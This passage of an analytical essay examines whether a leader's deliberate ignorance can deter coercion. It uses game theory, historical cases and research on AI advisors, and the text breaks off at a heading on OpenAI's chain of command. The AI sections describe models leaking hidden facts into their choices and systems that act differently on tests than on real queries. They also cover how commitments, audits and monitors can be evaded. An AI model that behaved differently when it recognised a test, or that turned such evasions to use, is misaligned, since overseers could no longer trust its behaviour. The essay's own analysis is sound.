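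The government then lists everyone who may know the facts: the depot staff, the quartermaster, a few planners and the advisor. Of these, only the advisor, whose messages the government can check, may meet or write to the leader until the order ends. Governments already keep some offices apart in this way. Schelling notes that a government's statistical office may want accurate incomes while its tax office wants the same figures to prosecute evaders. To get honest answers, the statistical office has to guarantee that it won't share them with the tax office. On the island, the government could cheat by leaving somebody off the list, such as a driver who has seen inside the depot. Even if the list is complete, the rule stops the people who know most about the island's defences from talking to the person responsible for them.

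Somebody on the list must be able to refill the depots without asking the leader. But if that person could also order the garrison home, the rival would send the ultimatum to them instead. The same is true of a deputy who takes over when the leader is ill, or a cabinet that can overrule the leader. Nobody who knows can therefore be allowed the power to concede. Separating knowledge from authority in this way weakens command, and it would be especially dangerous once fighting began.

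The payoffs of the crisis game give a rough idea of when a leader's ignorance is worthwhile. An ignorant leader loses 1 by failing to refill the depots when there is no threat, while visible ignorance saves 3 in a crisis. If a crisis arises in a share c of the years when the depots are low, ignorance is worthwhile only if 3c is greater than 1 − c. This means c must be above 25%, and few disputes are that dangerous. But if the named group refilled the depots almost as well as an informed leader would, cutting the peacetime loss to 0.1, c would need to be only a little over 3%.

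Monitoring could be light in ordinary times and strict in a crisis. Ordinarily, a records office outside the leader's control would copy every document that reached the leader and log every visitor and call. When an ultimatum seemed likely, the leader would move to a closed building with a small staff who did not know the count either. Guards would search everyone who came in, and clerks would read each message before passing it on. A government could keep up these restrictions for the two days of an ultimatum.

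A leader could cheat by using a route that nobody logs. In 1970, when the US government was trying to instigate a coup in Chile, President Nixon told CIA officials not to consult the committee that normally reviewed covert operations, according to a later US Senate investigation. Even a perfect record of the review committee's meetings would have shown nothing about the plan. A leader could also be told through hints, which the sociologist Erving Goffman, quoted by Schelling, described as deniable communication. An aide who says "I'm glad my son isn't posted to the island" can suggest to the leader that the island is in danger, and both can insist that it was small talk.

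Monitoring would also make the leader's conversations less useful. Aides would speak less frankly if a foreign power might read the log, and allied leaders might stop calling. If the clerks took ten minutes to clear each message, a warning that missiles would land in eight minutes would reach the leader too late. The building would therefore need an emergency line that bypassed the clerks, but the leader could also use that line to ask about the depots.

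The observers could come from a neutral state or from the rival itself. They would watch the doors, check the clerks' work and compare the log with what they saw. The leader's government might deceive them by using a second telephone room that they never found. Observers might also cheat. One who worked for the rival could tell the leader the missile count, so the observers would have to work without ever speaking to the leader.

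An end date would let the leader take back control of the island's supplies. If the order lapsed when the depots were full again, the leader could infer from each day it continued that they were not. If it lapsed when the leader declared the crisis over, the leader could declare that on the night of the ultimatum. A fixed calendar date avoids both problems, but the rival could wait for that date and send its ultimatum the next morning. One compromise is an order that renews every year unless the leader cancels it six months ahead. Cancelling would not help in a crisis that had already begun, but a leader with a good reason to see the figures would have to wait half a year.

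### What the shielding gives away

Naming the withheld fact may reveal it. If the government announced that its leader had not seen the island's missile count, allies, journalists and other hostile neighbours would wonder what was wrong with the count. The rival in the island crisis already has the number and would learn nothing new about it, but the leader would also hear the announcement.

Even without an announcement, a leader who notices a gap in the folder will know that the staff are hiding something. How much the gap reveals depends on when the staff withhold reports. Suppose the depots are low 20% of the time, and the staff withhold the stock reports every time the depots are low but only 10% of the time when the depots are full. In 100 periods, the leader would miss the reports in 20 periods of shortage and 8 periods when the depots were full. A leader who found the reports missing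 should therefore put the chance of a shortage at 20 in 28, or 71%.

That could be enough to make the leader concede. Suppose the leader loses 3 by conceding. Refusing loses 6 if the depots are low and nothing if they are full, because the rival would then back down. The leader should refuse only if the chance of a shortage is below 50%. The gap in the folder puts that chance at 71%, so the leader should concede.

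The best remedy is a standing routine like the leader's year-old order, which withholds every stock report, good or bad, so the leader's estimate stays at 20%. Each new leader could receive the same list of closed subjects on taking office, which would also give rivals years to watch the rule work. With the figures above, a partial routine would be enough, because the leader's estimate stays below 50% as long as the staff withhold the reports in more than a quarter of the periods when the depots are full.

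A government could also draw lots each quarter to decide which subjects to keep from its leader. Because the choice would be random, it would reveal nothing about the depots, and the leader would miss only some of the reports at any time. But the rival would have to see the result to believe that the leader had not been told, and it could then wait to issue its ultimatum until a quarter when the leader was receiving reports on missiles.

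### The rival as informant

The rival has a strong motive to end the leader's ignorance, but it cannot do so just by telling the leader the missile count. Schelling observes that communicating a commitment takes evidence as well as words, just as nobody can prove over the telephone that a cheque has a genuine signature. To prove the count, the rival might send a copy of the depot's own inventory, signed by the quartermaster.

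By using such evidence, the rival may lose a source just when it needs it most. The inventory would show the leader's security service that the rival had a spy in the depot. The leader's order therefore works best for facts that the rival knows but can't prove, or can prove only by exposing a source. It is almost useless for anything that a satellite can photograph, so the government could make the order more effective by storing its missiles underground.

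The rival also has to be able to see that isolation is keeping the evidence from the leader. Schelling argues that when both sides need to cooperate, a player cannot rationally leave a delivered letter unopened, because the sender will have assumed that he would open it and acted accordingly. Observers might therefore have to return the rival's letter with its seal unbroken before the rival commits itself to the threat.

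But the leader needs to receive offers, and the rival could hide its evidence in one. For example, the rival might propose that the garrison leave "with its remaining forty missiles, as listed in the attached inventory". If the clerks cut out the number, the leader would see the gap and the rival could complain that its offer never arrived. The government could announce in peacetime that it would accept offers only on a standard form, with spaces for dates, places and terms and no attachments. This would keep out the inventory, though the rival might still convey a shortage through the terms it proposed.

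The rival could instead publish the inventory. The closed building would keep newspapers from the leader, but ministers and members of parliament would read them. Any of them who could overrule the leader would then know the count and become the obvious target of the ultimatum.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Letting a hostile state watch a leader's office could make an attack easier. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses this problem for agreements in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some agreement would always be possible, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect. When they do reveal other secrets, there may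 be no level of openness that satisfies both states.

The model concerns weapons, but the same conflict arises over what a leader knows. Suppose observers raise the rival's estimate that the leader is ignorant from 10% to 60%, above the 40% needed to deter it. They also learn where the leader shelters and how orders reach the island, which cuts the loss the rival expects in a war from 6 to 2. The smaller loss raises the threshold to 4/6, or 67%. The rival's estimate is now below the threshold, so it sends the ultimatum even though it is more convinced that the leader is ignorant.

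Iraq is the clearest example in Coe and Vaynman. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office in charge of hiding the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out, but senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

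A leader who turned observers away for fear of assassination could expect a rival to conclude that the leader had read the count. A leader's office is an especially bad place to inspect because it holds war plans, negotiating positions and the leader's daily timetable. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is most dangerous when other secrets are kept alongside whatever the inspectors need to see.

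Between the world wars, Britain faced a problem much like the island's. According to Coe and Vaynman, it opposed arms inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks were. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. On the island, the rival knows about one empty depot, but observers checking the stock reports might discover several more.

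Narrower inspections can reduce the danger. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. Under the more limited final arrangements, a sensor at one missile factory would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

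An equivalent for the leader's office would be a team of checkers who read everything going in and told the rival only whether they had found a stock figure. Schelling describes a mediator who works this way, telling two parties whether their offers are compatible without revealing either one. The checkers would have to stay out of contact with the rival until the secrets they had read were out of date. The rival would also have to trust them, since it would see none of the documents. Coe and Vaynman warn that one side may think a third party is biased, and the other may fear that its enemy has infiltrated the third party.

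### The rival's spies as witnesses

The rival might find its own spies more convincing than any official observer. Schelling reports the physicist Leo Szilard's paradox that a state might want to give foreign spies immunity rather than prosecute them. The spies may be the only people who can persuade their own government that the state is not preparing a surprise attack. By the same reasoning, the leader's government might leave a known spy in the leader's private office.

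Spies have provided this sort of reassurance before. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could easily follow the work. But a leader can learn the missile count in seconds, and nothing visible changes afterwards.

If the spy in the private office would detect 70% of the ways the leader might learn the count, the spy would still report that nothing had happened for 30% of leaders who had looked. That report is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if the leader has not looked, which would raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader does not know from 10% to only 27%. A single spy would have to detect more than five looks in six to raise it above 40%. Two spies who each detected 70% and failed independently would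 raise it to 55%, but two spies in the same office would probably both miss a conversation held in the garden.

Once the rival suspected that its spies had the government's protection, it would have to consider whether the government was also feeding them false information. A spy who saw a year of carefully prepared folders would sincerely report that the leader knew nothing, even if the leader had been told elsewhere. The government could not announce the spies' immunity without raising this suspicion. A spy left in the private office would also, like an inspector, report much more than the absence of a missile count.

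### Judging what a leader knew

In early 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States until an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. Political Wire's *Biden Says Chinese Spy Balloon Was Likely an Accident* (2023) reports that President Biden said on 17 June he did not think China's leadership had known where it was. Three days later he told donors that President Xi Jinping had been upset because "he didn't know it was there". The Irish Times' *Biden says dictator Xi not informed about spy balloon by officials* (2023) quotes an official briefed on the intelligence, who said this matched the American government's private assessment.

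So a government can come to believe from its own intelligence that a rival leader was ignorant, without any certificate or observer. The belief about Xi was convenient for Biden, who was trying to repair relations with China, but the private assessment suggests that it was sincere. Xi's ignorance was also easier to believe because it was embarrassing. He had little to gain by pretending that his officials had not told him, whereas the leader on the island gains a great deal by seeming ignorant.

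China's foreign ministry called Biden's remarks "extremely absurd and irresponsible" (The Washington Times, 2023). Biden had also called Xi a dictator, so the ministry may not have been disputing the claim about the balloon. Two days after the fundraiser, Biden was asked about China again and said he would not avoid stating what he thought were the facts (Hong Kong Free Press, *Dismissing tensions, US Pres. Joe Biden expects to see China's Xi*, 2023).

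The balloon incident is weak evidence about deliberate ignorance, because nothing in these accounts suggests that Xi had chosen not to know. The United States also shot the balloon down despite his ignorance. Biden spoke months afterwards, when a mistake would have done him little harm, whereas the rival on the island has to judge the leader's ignorance before risking a war. The Irish Times adds that other American officials were surprised to hear Biden discuss such sensitive information in public. If governments usually keep these assessments secret, a leader who really was ignorant might never learn whether the rival believed it.

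In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave President Eisenhower a chance to claim ignorance. On 1 May, about two weeks before they were due to meet at a summit in Paris, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. The American government said it had lost a weather plane. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive. The State Department then admitted that a spy flight had probably taken place, but denied that the authorities in Washington had approved it.

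Documents published by the U.S. Department of State record the thinking on both sides. On 7 May the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, recommended denying, if possible, that Eisenhower had known about the flight, and taking drastic action to prevent another. Two days later, at a reception in Moscow, Khrushchev asked what the Soviets could think of a government in which such an operation could go ahead without permission. He later said he suspected the government had secretly known. A diplomat recalls in ADST's oral history *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (2015) that Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, offered to resign and take responsibility.

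Eisenhower rejected the excuse. On 9 May his Secretary of State acknowledged that the president had authorised such intelligence gathering in general, though not specific missions. Eisenhower later told congressional leaders he agreed that Khrushchev had tried to give him a way out, but he regarded the flights as his own responsibility. Senator William Fulbright thought a disavowal would have been wiser.

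A disavowal would also have been false. A White House note of 25 April, apparently about the U-2, records that an aide checked with the president and then cleared one more operation, provided it took place before 1 May. Yet on 24 May Eisenhower instructed officials not to give the impression that he had approved specific flights or their timing, so his administration was overstating his ignorance even while it accepted responsibility.

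Khrushchev's offer is poor evidence that a rival will believe a claim of ignorance, because he had practical reasons to make it. He had invited Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union that June. Schelling describes a policeman who would rather not notice a driver disobeying his signals, because he would then have to stop what he is doing and write a ticket. Khrushchev may have wanted to avoid a similar obligation. He also told Thompson that the Soviets had not protested about the flights because, when they had once done so, the Americans blandly denied all knowledge of them.

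His question at the reception also shows how a claim of ignorance can alarm a rival. If Eisenhower had not known, someone else in Washington could send aircraft over the Soviet Union on the eve of a summit. Khrushchev told Thompson that the Soviets could not help suspecting that someone had done so to wreck the meeting. This is less of a problem for the leader on the island, because the order concerns information about stocks and leaves the leader in command of the troops. But a rival that saw missile reports bypassing the leader might wonder whether other matters bypassed the leader too.

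The Church Committee, which investigated CIA assassination plots for the Senate in 1975, took testimony from the officials involved and examined the government's own files. This was far better access than any foreign rival would have. Yet according to its *Findings and Conclusions*, the committee could not establish whether presidents had authorised the plots to kill Fidel Castro and the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba. It also could not tell whether the conflicting evidence came from successful "plausible denial" or from a real failure of control. Three of the presidents were dead or otherwise unable to speak for themselves.

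The committee failed partly because officials had used euphemisms and indirect language so that presidents could later deny knowledge. Its failure shows how little an investigation may establish if nobody starts a log until after the crisis. It does not show that monitored isolation would fail, since a log kept at the time by people outside the leader's control might do much better.

The named group on the island uncomfortably resembles one of the arrangements that the Church Committee, a U.S. Senate inquiry, criticised. The committee found that the bodies reviewing covert action had served as "circuit breakers" for presidents, keeping the decisions out of the Oval Office. It warned that this risked confusion and rashness where sober judgment mattered most. It also held that the presidents should have known about the plots, whether or not they did. A parliament that took the same view of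 the missile reports might well summon the quartermaster to a televised hearing.

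## When the advisor knows what the leader does not

A complete log of the leader's reading could prove that the leader never saw the missile count, but the ultimatum might still succeed because the advisor has seen it. If the leader asks whether to withdraw and the advisor says yes because the depots are low, the garrison leaves just as it would have if the leader had read the reports.

### Whether the reply depends on the fact

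A government that defends itself with ignorance could be claiming that the leader does not know the count, that nobody in the leader's office knows it, or that the state's reply to the ultimatum does not depend on it. The ultimatum would still succeed if nobody in the office knew the count but the garrison's commander had standing permission to withdraw when missiles ran short. It would fail, even against a leader who had read every report, if that leader had irrevocably given up the power to order a withdrawal.

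The success of coercion therefore depends on whether the count affects the reply. The rival wants the garrison off the island, and it cares what the leader knows only because that helps it predict what the leader's state will do. Keeping the leader ignorant is one way to stop the count from affecting the reply, but the count may still affect it in another way.

Statisticians call the required property conditional independence. Let D be the state's reply, F the withheld fact and G all the public information. The reply is independent of the fact, given the public information, if P(D | F, G) = P(D | G). This means that someone who knew everything public could not predict the reply any better by also learning the withheld fact.

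An uninformed leader can easily break this condition. Suppose, as before, that the depots are low 20% of the time, and that the leader loses 6 by refusing when they are low and 3 by conceding in any case. Without advice, the leader refuses, because the expected loss from refusing is only 1.2 (20% of 6). Now suppose an advisor has seen the count and recommends withdrawal whenever the depots are low. The advisor never mentions missiles, but the leader knows that the advisor is well informed and follows the recommendation.

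| Depots | Reply of an ignorant leader without advice | Reply of an ignorant leader who follows an informed advisor | Reply of an informed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuse | Concede | Concede |
| Full | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The last two columns are the same. The leader could truthfully swear never to have seen the count, and the rival would still get its concession whenever the depots were low.

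Vaguer advice is almost as damaging. If the advisor recommends withdrawal 90% of the time when the depots are low and 10% of the time when they are full, the chance of a shortage given that recommendation is 69%. Conceding is the better choice when that chance is above 50%, so the leader concedes. When the depots are low, the leader now refuses only one time in ten, and the rival can expect to gain 3 from a threat.

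Independence alone does not deter a rival, since a leader who always concedes also satisfies the equation. Public information must also lead the leader to refuse. The independence does not have to be perfect. A rival that knows the depots are low will hold back if it thinks the chance of a refusal is above 40%, so the government can tolerate an advisor who occasionally reveals the count.

### An advisor that nobody told

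Even if the government keeps the stock reports from the advisor too, the advisor may still work out whether there is a shortage. Suppose the newspapers report extra supply flights, a rush order for missile parts and cancelled leave at the depot, and each of these is 1.6 times as likely in a shortage as otherwise. If the clues are independent, all three together are about 4.1 times as likely in a shortage. That raises the chance of a shortage from 20% to just over 50%, which is enough to make conceding the better reply. A busy staff might miss the pattern, but an AI system that reads every newspaper and shipping notice probably would not.

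Language models can draw this kind of conclusion even from facts scattered through their training data. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it without writing out any reasoning. The researchers concluded that such inference could be an obstacle to making models safe by removing dangerous knowledge from their training data.

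*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) had a more reassuring result. All the models it tested were poor at combining facts learned in training, even when the related facts had appeared side by side. But the models combined the same facts easily when the researchers put them in the prompt, which is how an advisor would receive the day's news. Models have also improved greatly since 2024.

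An inference from newspapers does not violate the independence condition, because the reply depends only on public information, but the leader still concedes. The government would therefore have to show that the public evidence still favoured refusing, however cleverly someone analysed it. This is harder to show when the advisor is more capable.

Developers can at least limit what a model remembers about particular people, places and events. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this by replacing every name in the training text with a placeholder, so the model cannot learn to associate a fact with a name. Developers also replace the names in each question, then restore them in the answer. This might help with an old fact, such as a flaw in the missiles' design that engineers have discussed in print for years. It would do little to hide a new shortage, because the model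 would still see a report of six supply flights even if a placeholder replaced the island's name.

Proving that the advisor is ignorant also means checking the advisor's channels of information as well as the leader's. This should be easier for an AI system than for a person, since everything it learns during the crisis arrives as data that a log can record.

### An advisor that must not use what it knows

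Alternatively, the advisor could know the count, so that it can arrange resupply, but have orders to advise the leader as if it did not. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested how well language models do something similar. Zhang wrote 480 short scenes in which a model speaks as a character who cannot hear, see or understand something the model can read. In one, two mechanics discuss in Spanish where someone has hidden a mirror. The character listening to them does not know Spanish, and a companion then asks what they said.

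Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often the replies named the fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they named the twin's, which cancels out guesses. The score is 0 if the hidden fact has no effect and 100 if it always appears. This is close to a direct test of whether the output is independent of the withheld fact, since only that fact differs between twins.

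Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 67 on average for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech it could not hear. Yet most of them answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive. The hidden facts also affected the models' choices. When four of the models had to choose which of two places a character would search, moving the hidden object to one place made them 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose that place. An advisor that behaved like this could never mention the missile count and still steer the leader towards withdrawal.

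Five of six proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored no more than 1 in any of the main conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored as high as 36, although in another condition more reasoning effort cut its score from 26 to 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 when Zhang changed the prompt's instructions, character description, layout and question.

If every leak led to a concession, a leak rate of 21% would still leave the leader refusing 79% of the time, well above the 40% that deters the rival. But a leader who wanted to know the count could keep asking in different words. If each attempt had an independent 21% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 61% of the time, and the leader would refuse only 39% of the time.

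The most reliable remedy in the study was to keep the hidden fact out of the model's input and describe only what the character could observe. Across four kinds of hidden information, this cut the open-weight models' average score from 61 to zero. A government could do the same with two systems, one that reads the stock reports and arranges resupply and another that advises the leader. The second system would be an ignorant advisor and could draw its own conclusions from the supply flights.

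### An advisor with a fixed reply

A government could instead make the count irrelevant by authorising the advisor to answer any ultimatum about the island and instructing it to refuse every one. The reply would then be the same whatever the depots contained and whoever knew. If the arrangement held, the leader could read the stock reports again and refill the depots. In the crisis game, that is worth 1 to the leader if there is no threat, compared with 0 for an ignorant leader.

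The obvious drawback is that the advisor would also refuse to concede when refusing would be disastrous. The government could write in exceptions, but many sensible ones would make the advisor's decision depend on the missile count again. For example, an advisor allowed to concede "if the garrison faces certain defeat" would have to consider how many missiles the garrison has left.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes holding an AI agent to its commitments without relying on its willingness to comply. An outside checker called the Airlock controls access to whatever the contract protects. Before acting, the agent must find a proof that the action meets its obligations, and the Airlock checks the proof. On the island, an Airlock on the military network might block any withdrawal order the advisor sends before a certain date, but it would not stop the leader from telephoning the garrison's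 commander.

The rival can make commitments of this kind too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems' ability to make commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship. The rival might bind its own system to storm the island unless the garrison left. If each government made its commitment before learning of the other's, the assault would go ahead although neither wanted it.

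If the advisor gives a fixed reply, the rival no longer needs to know what the leader has read, but it does need proof of the advisor's instructions.

### Delegating with secret instructions

Economists have studied a similar problem, called strategic delegation, in which someone gains an advantage by sending an agent to act for them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that an agent with irreversible instructions is a commitment device, an idea it traces to Schelling. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when players' contracts with their agents are common knowledge, any Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, can become the only equilibrium.

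*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates what happens when the contract is secret. A proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. But the responder could hire an agent whose contract pays only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. A proposer who can read that contract will offer $5.

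If the proposer cannot read the agent's contract, the offer cannot depend on its terms. The responder might as well choose a contract that makes the agent do what is best for the responder, given the offer the proposer will make. The proposer can work this out and treats the agent much like the responder. Katz (1991) used this reasoning in *Game-Playing Agents* to argue that unseen contracts leave the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. Secret delegation therefore has no effect on the result of a game with only one Nash equilibrium.

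Katz's argument assumes that the principal, who hires the agent, shares the agent's preferences over income and effort, and that everybody knows of a contract that would solve the usual problems of managing an agent. Where these conditions fail, Katz found that terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk can commit the agent as a side effect. An AI advisor might be committed in a similar way. If a company had built a model for millions of customers and trained it to resist pressure from strangers, the rival might find that trait more believable than a secret instruction the leader wrote for the crisis.

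Unseen contracts can also matter when one player moves after the other. The bargaining game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the proposer offers $5 because he expects the responder to refuse $1. That expectation is normally foolish, since a responder offered $1 would take it, but an agent with a tough contract would refuse. Because the proposer never offers $1, the tough contract costs the responder only the agent's fee. Koçkesen and Ok proved that such outcomes can still occur when the contract is secret, provided that the proposer sees that the responder has hired an agent. In this example, the proposer will offer $5 only if he thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough, because a 20% chance of keeping $5 is worth the same as a certain $1.

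The equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody and accepts $1 also remains, but Koçkesen and Ok consider it less reasonable. Hiring an agent costs money, and a responder who meant to accept $1 could have done so for free, so hiring one suggests that the contract is tough. Under a stricter definition of equilibrium based on this reasoning, the responder always hires an agent if the fee is low enough.

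The island crisis has the same structure. A threatened leader would concede, but there is another equilibrium in which the rival makes no threat because it expects a refusal. An informed leader gets 1 in that equilibrium instead of −3. If the result for markets extends to states, the leader might therefore deter the rival by visibly handing the reply to an agent with secret instructions, provided that doing so lowered the leader's payoff by less than 4. But an AI advisor is a poor way to send this signal. If a government already uses one for budgets and weather reports, the rival can't infer from its use how it has been instructed to answer an ultimatum.

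The result also requires that the contract be hard to change. Once the proposer has offered $1, the responder and the agent can split an extra dollar by cancelling the tough contract. Koçkesen and Ok accept that if the two are equally well informed and can renegotiate without cost at any time, delegation cannot work as a commitment, whether or not outsiders saw the original contract. On the night of the ultimatum, the leader could gain 3 by changing the advisor's instructions from "refuse" to "concede". A human agent might demand a share of that gain or resign in protest, but an AI advisor would probably do neither.

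Ignorance can sometimes prevent such a change. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, consider a principal who cannot see the other side's move. The agent may report that the other side has moved and that both principal and agent would now gain from a new contract. Because the principal cannot check this and the agent might be lying to get better terms, the principal may refuse. This preserves the original commitment in a simple bargaining game, but not in another of their examples, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

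This would give a leader another use for isolation, because a leader who never hears of the ultimatum has no reason to rewrite the reply. But the protection in the model comes partly from the leader's distrust of an agent with its own interests, and a leader would probably believe an AI advisor that had no pay at stake.

A government might publish the advisor's instructions and then secretly change them. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied public contracts that can be secretly renegotiated when agents know things their principals do not. They found that the announcement can still have some effect, depending on how one agent's best action changes with the other's and how the opponent's actions directly affect the principal. The advisor on the island also knows more than the leader, but the agents in that model act at the same time, while the leader's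 state replies after receiving the ultimatum.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that delegation can be useful even when no outsider sees it. The benefit depends partly on whether the game might repeat, how likely the other side is to observe the delegation, and whether the agent has a financial incentive or simply receives a strategy to follow. An AI advisor is closer to an agent that receives a strategy.

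The experimental evidence is discouraging for the leader. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum game in which some players used delegates. When the proposer could not see the contract of the responder's delegate, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought the delegate more likely to accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment's rules differed from their model's. Still, a rival might assume that an advisor it cannot inspect is softer than the leader.

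### Agents that can read each other

Secret instructions would no longer be a problem if the rival could read them and be sure that they controlled the reply. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this ideal case in 2004. In his games, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

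The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays, so two copies cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player who substitutes any other program provokes betrayal and gets at most the payoff from mutual betrayal, so neither player has a reason to switch.

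This program is brittle, because one extra space in the other's code ends the cooperation. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they find a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise betray. No opponent can exploit such a program. Two copies cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Language models can now write programs for these games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that the models developed ways of analysing their opponents' code and adapted their strategies.

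On the island, only the rival would need to read the other side's code. Its analysts would check whether the stock reports feed into the part of the program that answers ultimatums. If they do not, and nothing else carries the same information, the reply does not depend on the count, whatever anyone in the capital knows. A neural network is much harder to check because its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers rather than instructions that an analyst can read line by line.

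Reading the code is useless if the government can secretly swap the program. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both players can always replace whatever program they submitted with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players betray each other again. The theorem also shows the limits of testing a system from the outside. If the rival sees only how the advisor answers a set of test questions, the government can use a system that behaves differently on every other question. The tests are informative only if the advisor cannot distinguish them from a real ultimatum.

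Full openness would also expose secrets, just as inspecting the leader's office would. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers to divide it without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Without an inspection, the first country would not risk a sneak attack, because attacking the wrong place would hurt it more than attacking the right place would help. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, receive an offer suited to a weak country, and go to war.

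DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device that reads the other's device before revealing anything. The second country's device would reveal that country's secrets only to a device committed to a fair division and no sneak attack. If the other side submitted anything else, the device would reveal nothing and punish that side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. These outcomes include every efficient one.

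They also describe a program that does this without requiring identical code. It simulates the other side's program and cooperates if that program would. So that the programs don't simulate each other forever, each has a small chance, every time it runs, of cooperating without simulating the other, which makes it slightly exploitable. If that chance is 1%, nobody can gain more than about 2% of the game's largest payoff by submitting a different program.

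The theorem does not rule out coercion of the leader in the island example. If the rival is determined to threaten, the leader can do no better than concede and get −3. If the leader is determined to refuse, the rival can do no better than make no threat and get 0. The theorem therefore allows both peace, which gives an informed leader 1 and the rival 0, and concession, which gives them −3 and 4. Devices that can read each other may help two states avoid a war that neither wants, but they do not determine which state gives way.

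DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet when they wrote. A player would have to show that the shared code really governs its behaviour, and the code itself may reveal private information. They suggest separating the strategy code from the code that holds secrets, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other fully and report only what the devices agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Hostile states would still have to agree on who built the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that separately trained neural networks could interpret each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated, which rival states are unlikely to do.

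### What the rival must believe

Short of that ideal, a fixed reply deters the rival only if the rival believes four things: that a particular advisor will answer, that the leader will consult no other, that nobody will change the advisor during the crisis, and that the leader will not overrule the advisor. Suppose the rival treats these as independent and expects a concession if any of them is false. To be 40% sure of all four, it must be almost 80% sure of each.

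To know which advisor will answer, the rival needs the name of the model, its instructions, its permissions and a list of the data the system can reach. A developer's published specification could describe how the model should behave, and signed evidence from the hardware could show which software a particular machine is running.

Neither measure would reveal whether the leader keeps another copy of the same model in the next room, loaded with the stock reports, or asks a retired general. Showing that the leader consults nobody else is much like showing that nobody has told the leader the count, and it requires the same monitoring of visitors, calls and screens.

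The advisor must also remain unchanged until the ultimatum expires. A check on Monday does not rule out new instructions on Tuesday night, when the leader has the most to gain from them. The rival would need either continuous evidence that the advisor has not changed or a lock that the leader's own engineers could not open in time.

The possibility that the leader will overrule the computer may be the hardest to exclude, because the garrison's commander will normally obey the leader instead. The leader's ignorance is useful again here because it removes the motive to overrule. Once the ultimatum has arrived, a leader who knows that the depots are low gains 3 by overruling the refusal. A leader who still puts the chance of a shortage at 20% expects to lose 1.2 by letting the refusal stand and 3 by conceding. Unless the government can make overruling physically impossible, the rival will still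 want to know whether the leader has seen the count.

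## What published specifications and outside audits can show about an AI advisor

If the leader's government claimed that its AI advisor would refuse every ultimatum, the rival would want to know how the underlying model behaves and whether its instructions control it. If a commercial developer built the model, the rival's analysts could start with the developer's model specification, a published statement of how the model is meant to behave. They could also ask for an audit, in which outsiders examine the system and report whether the government's claim is true.

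### OpenAI's chain of command

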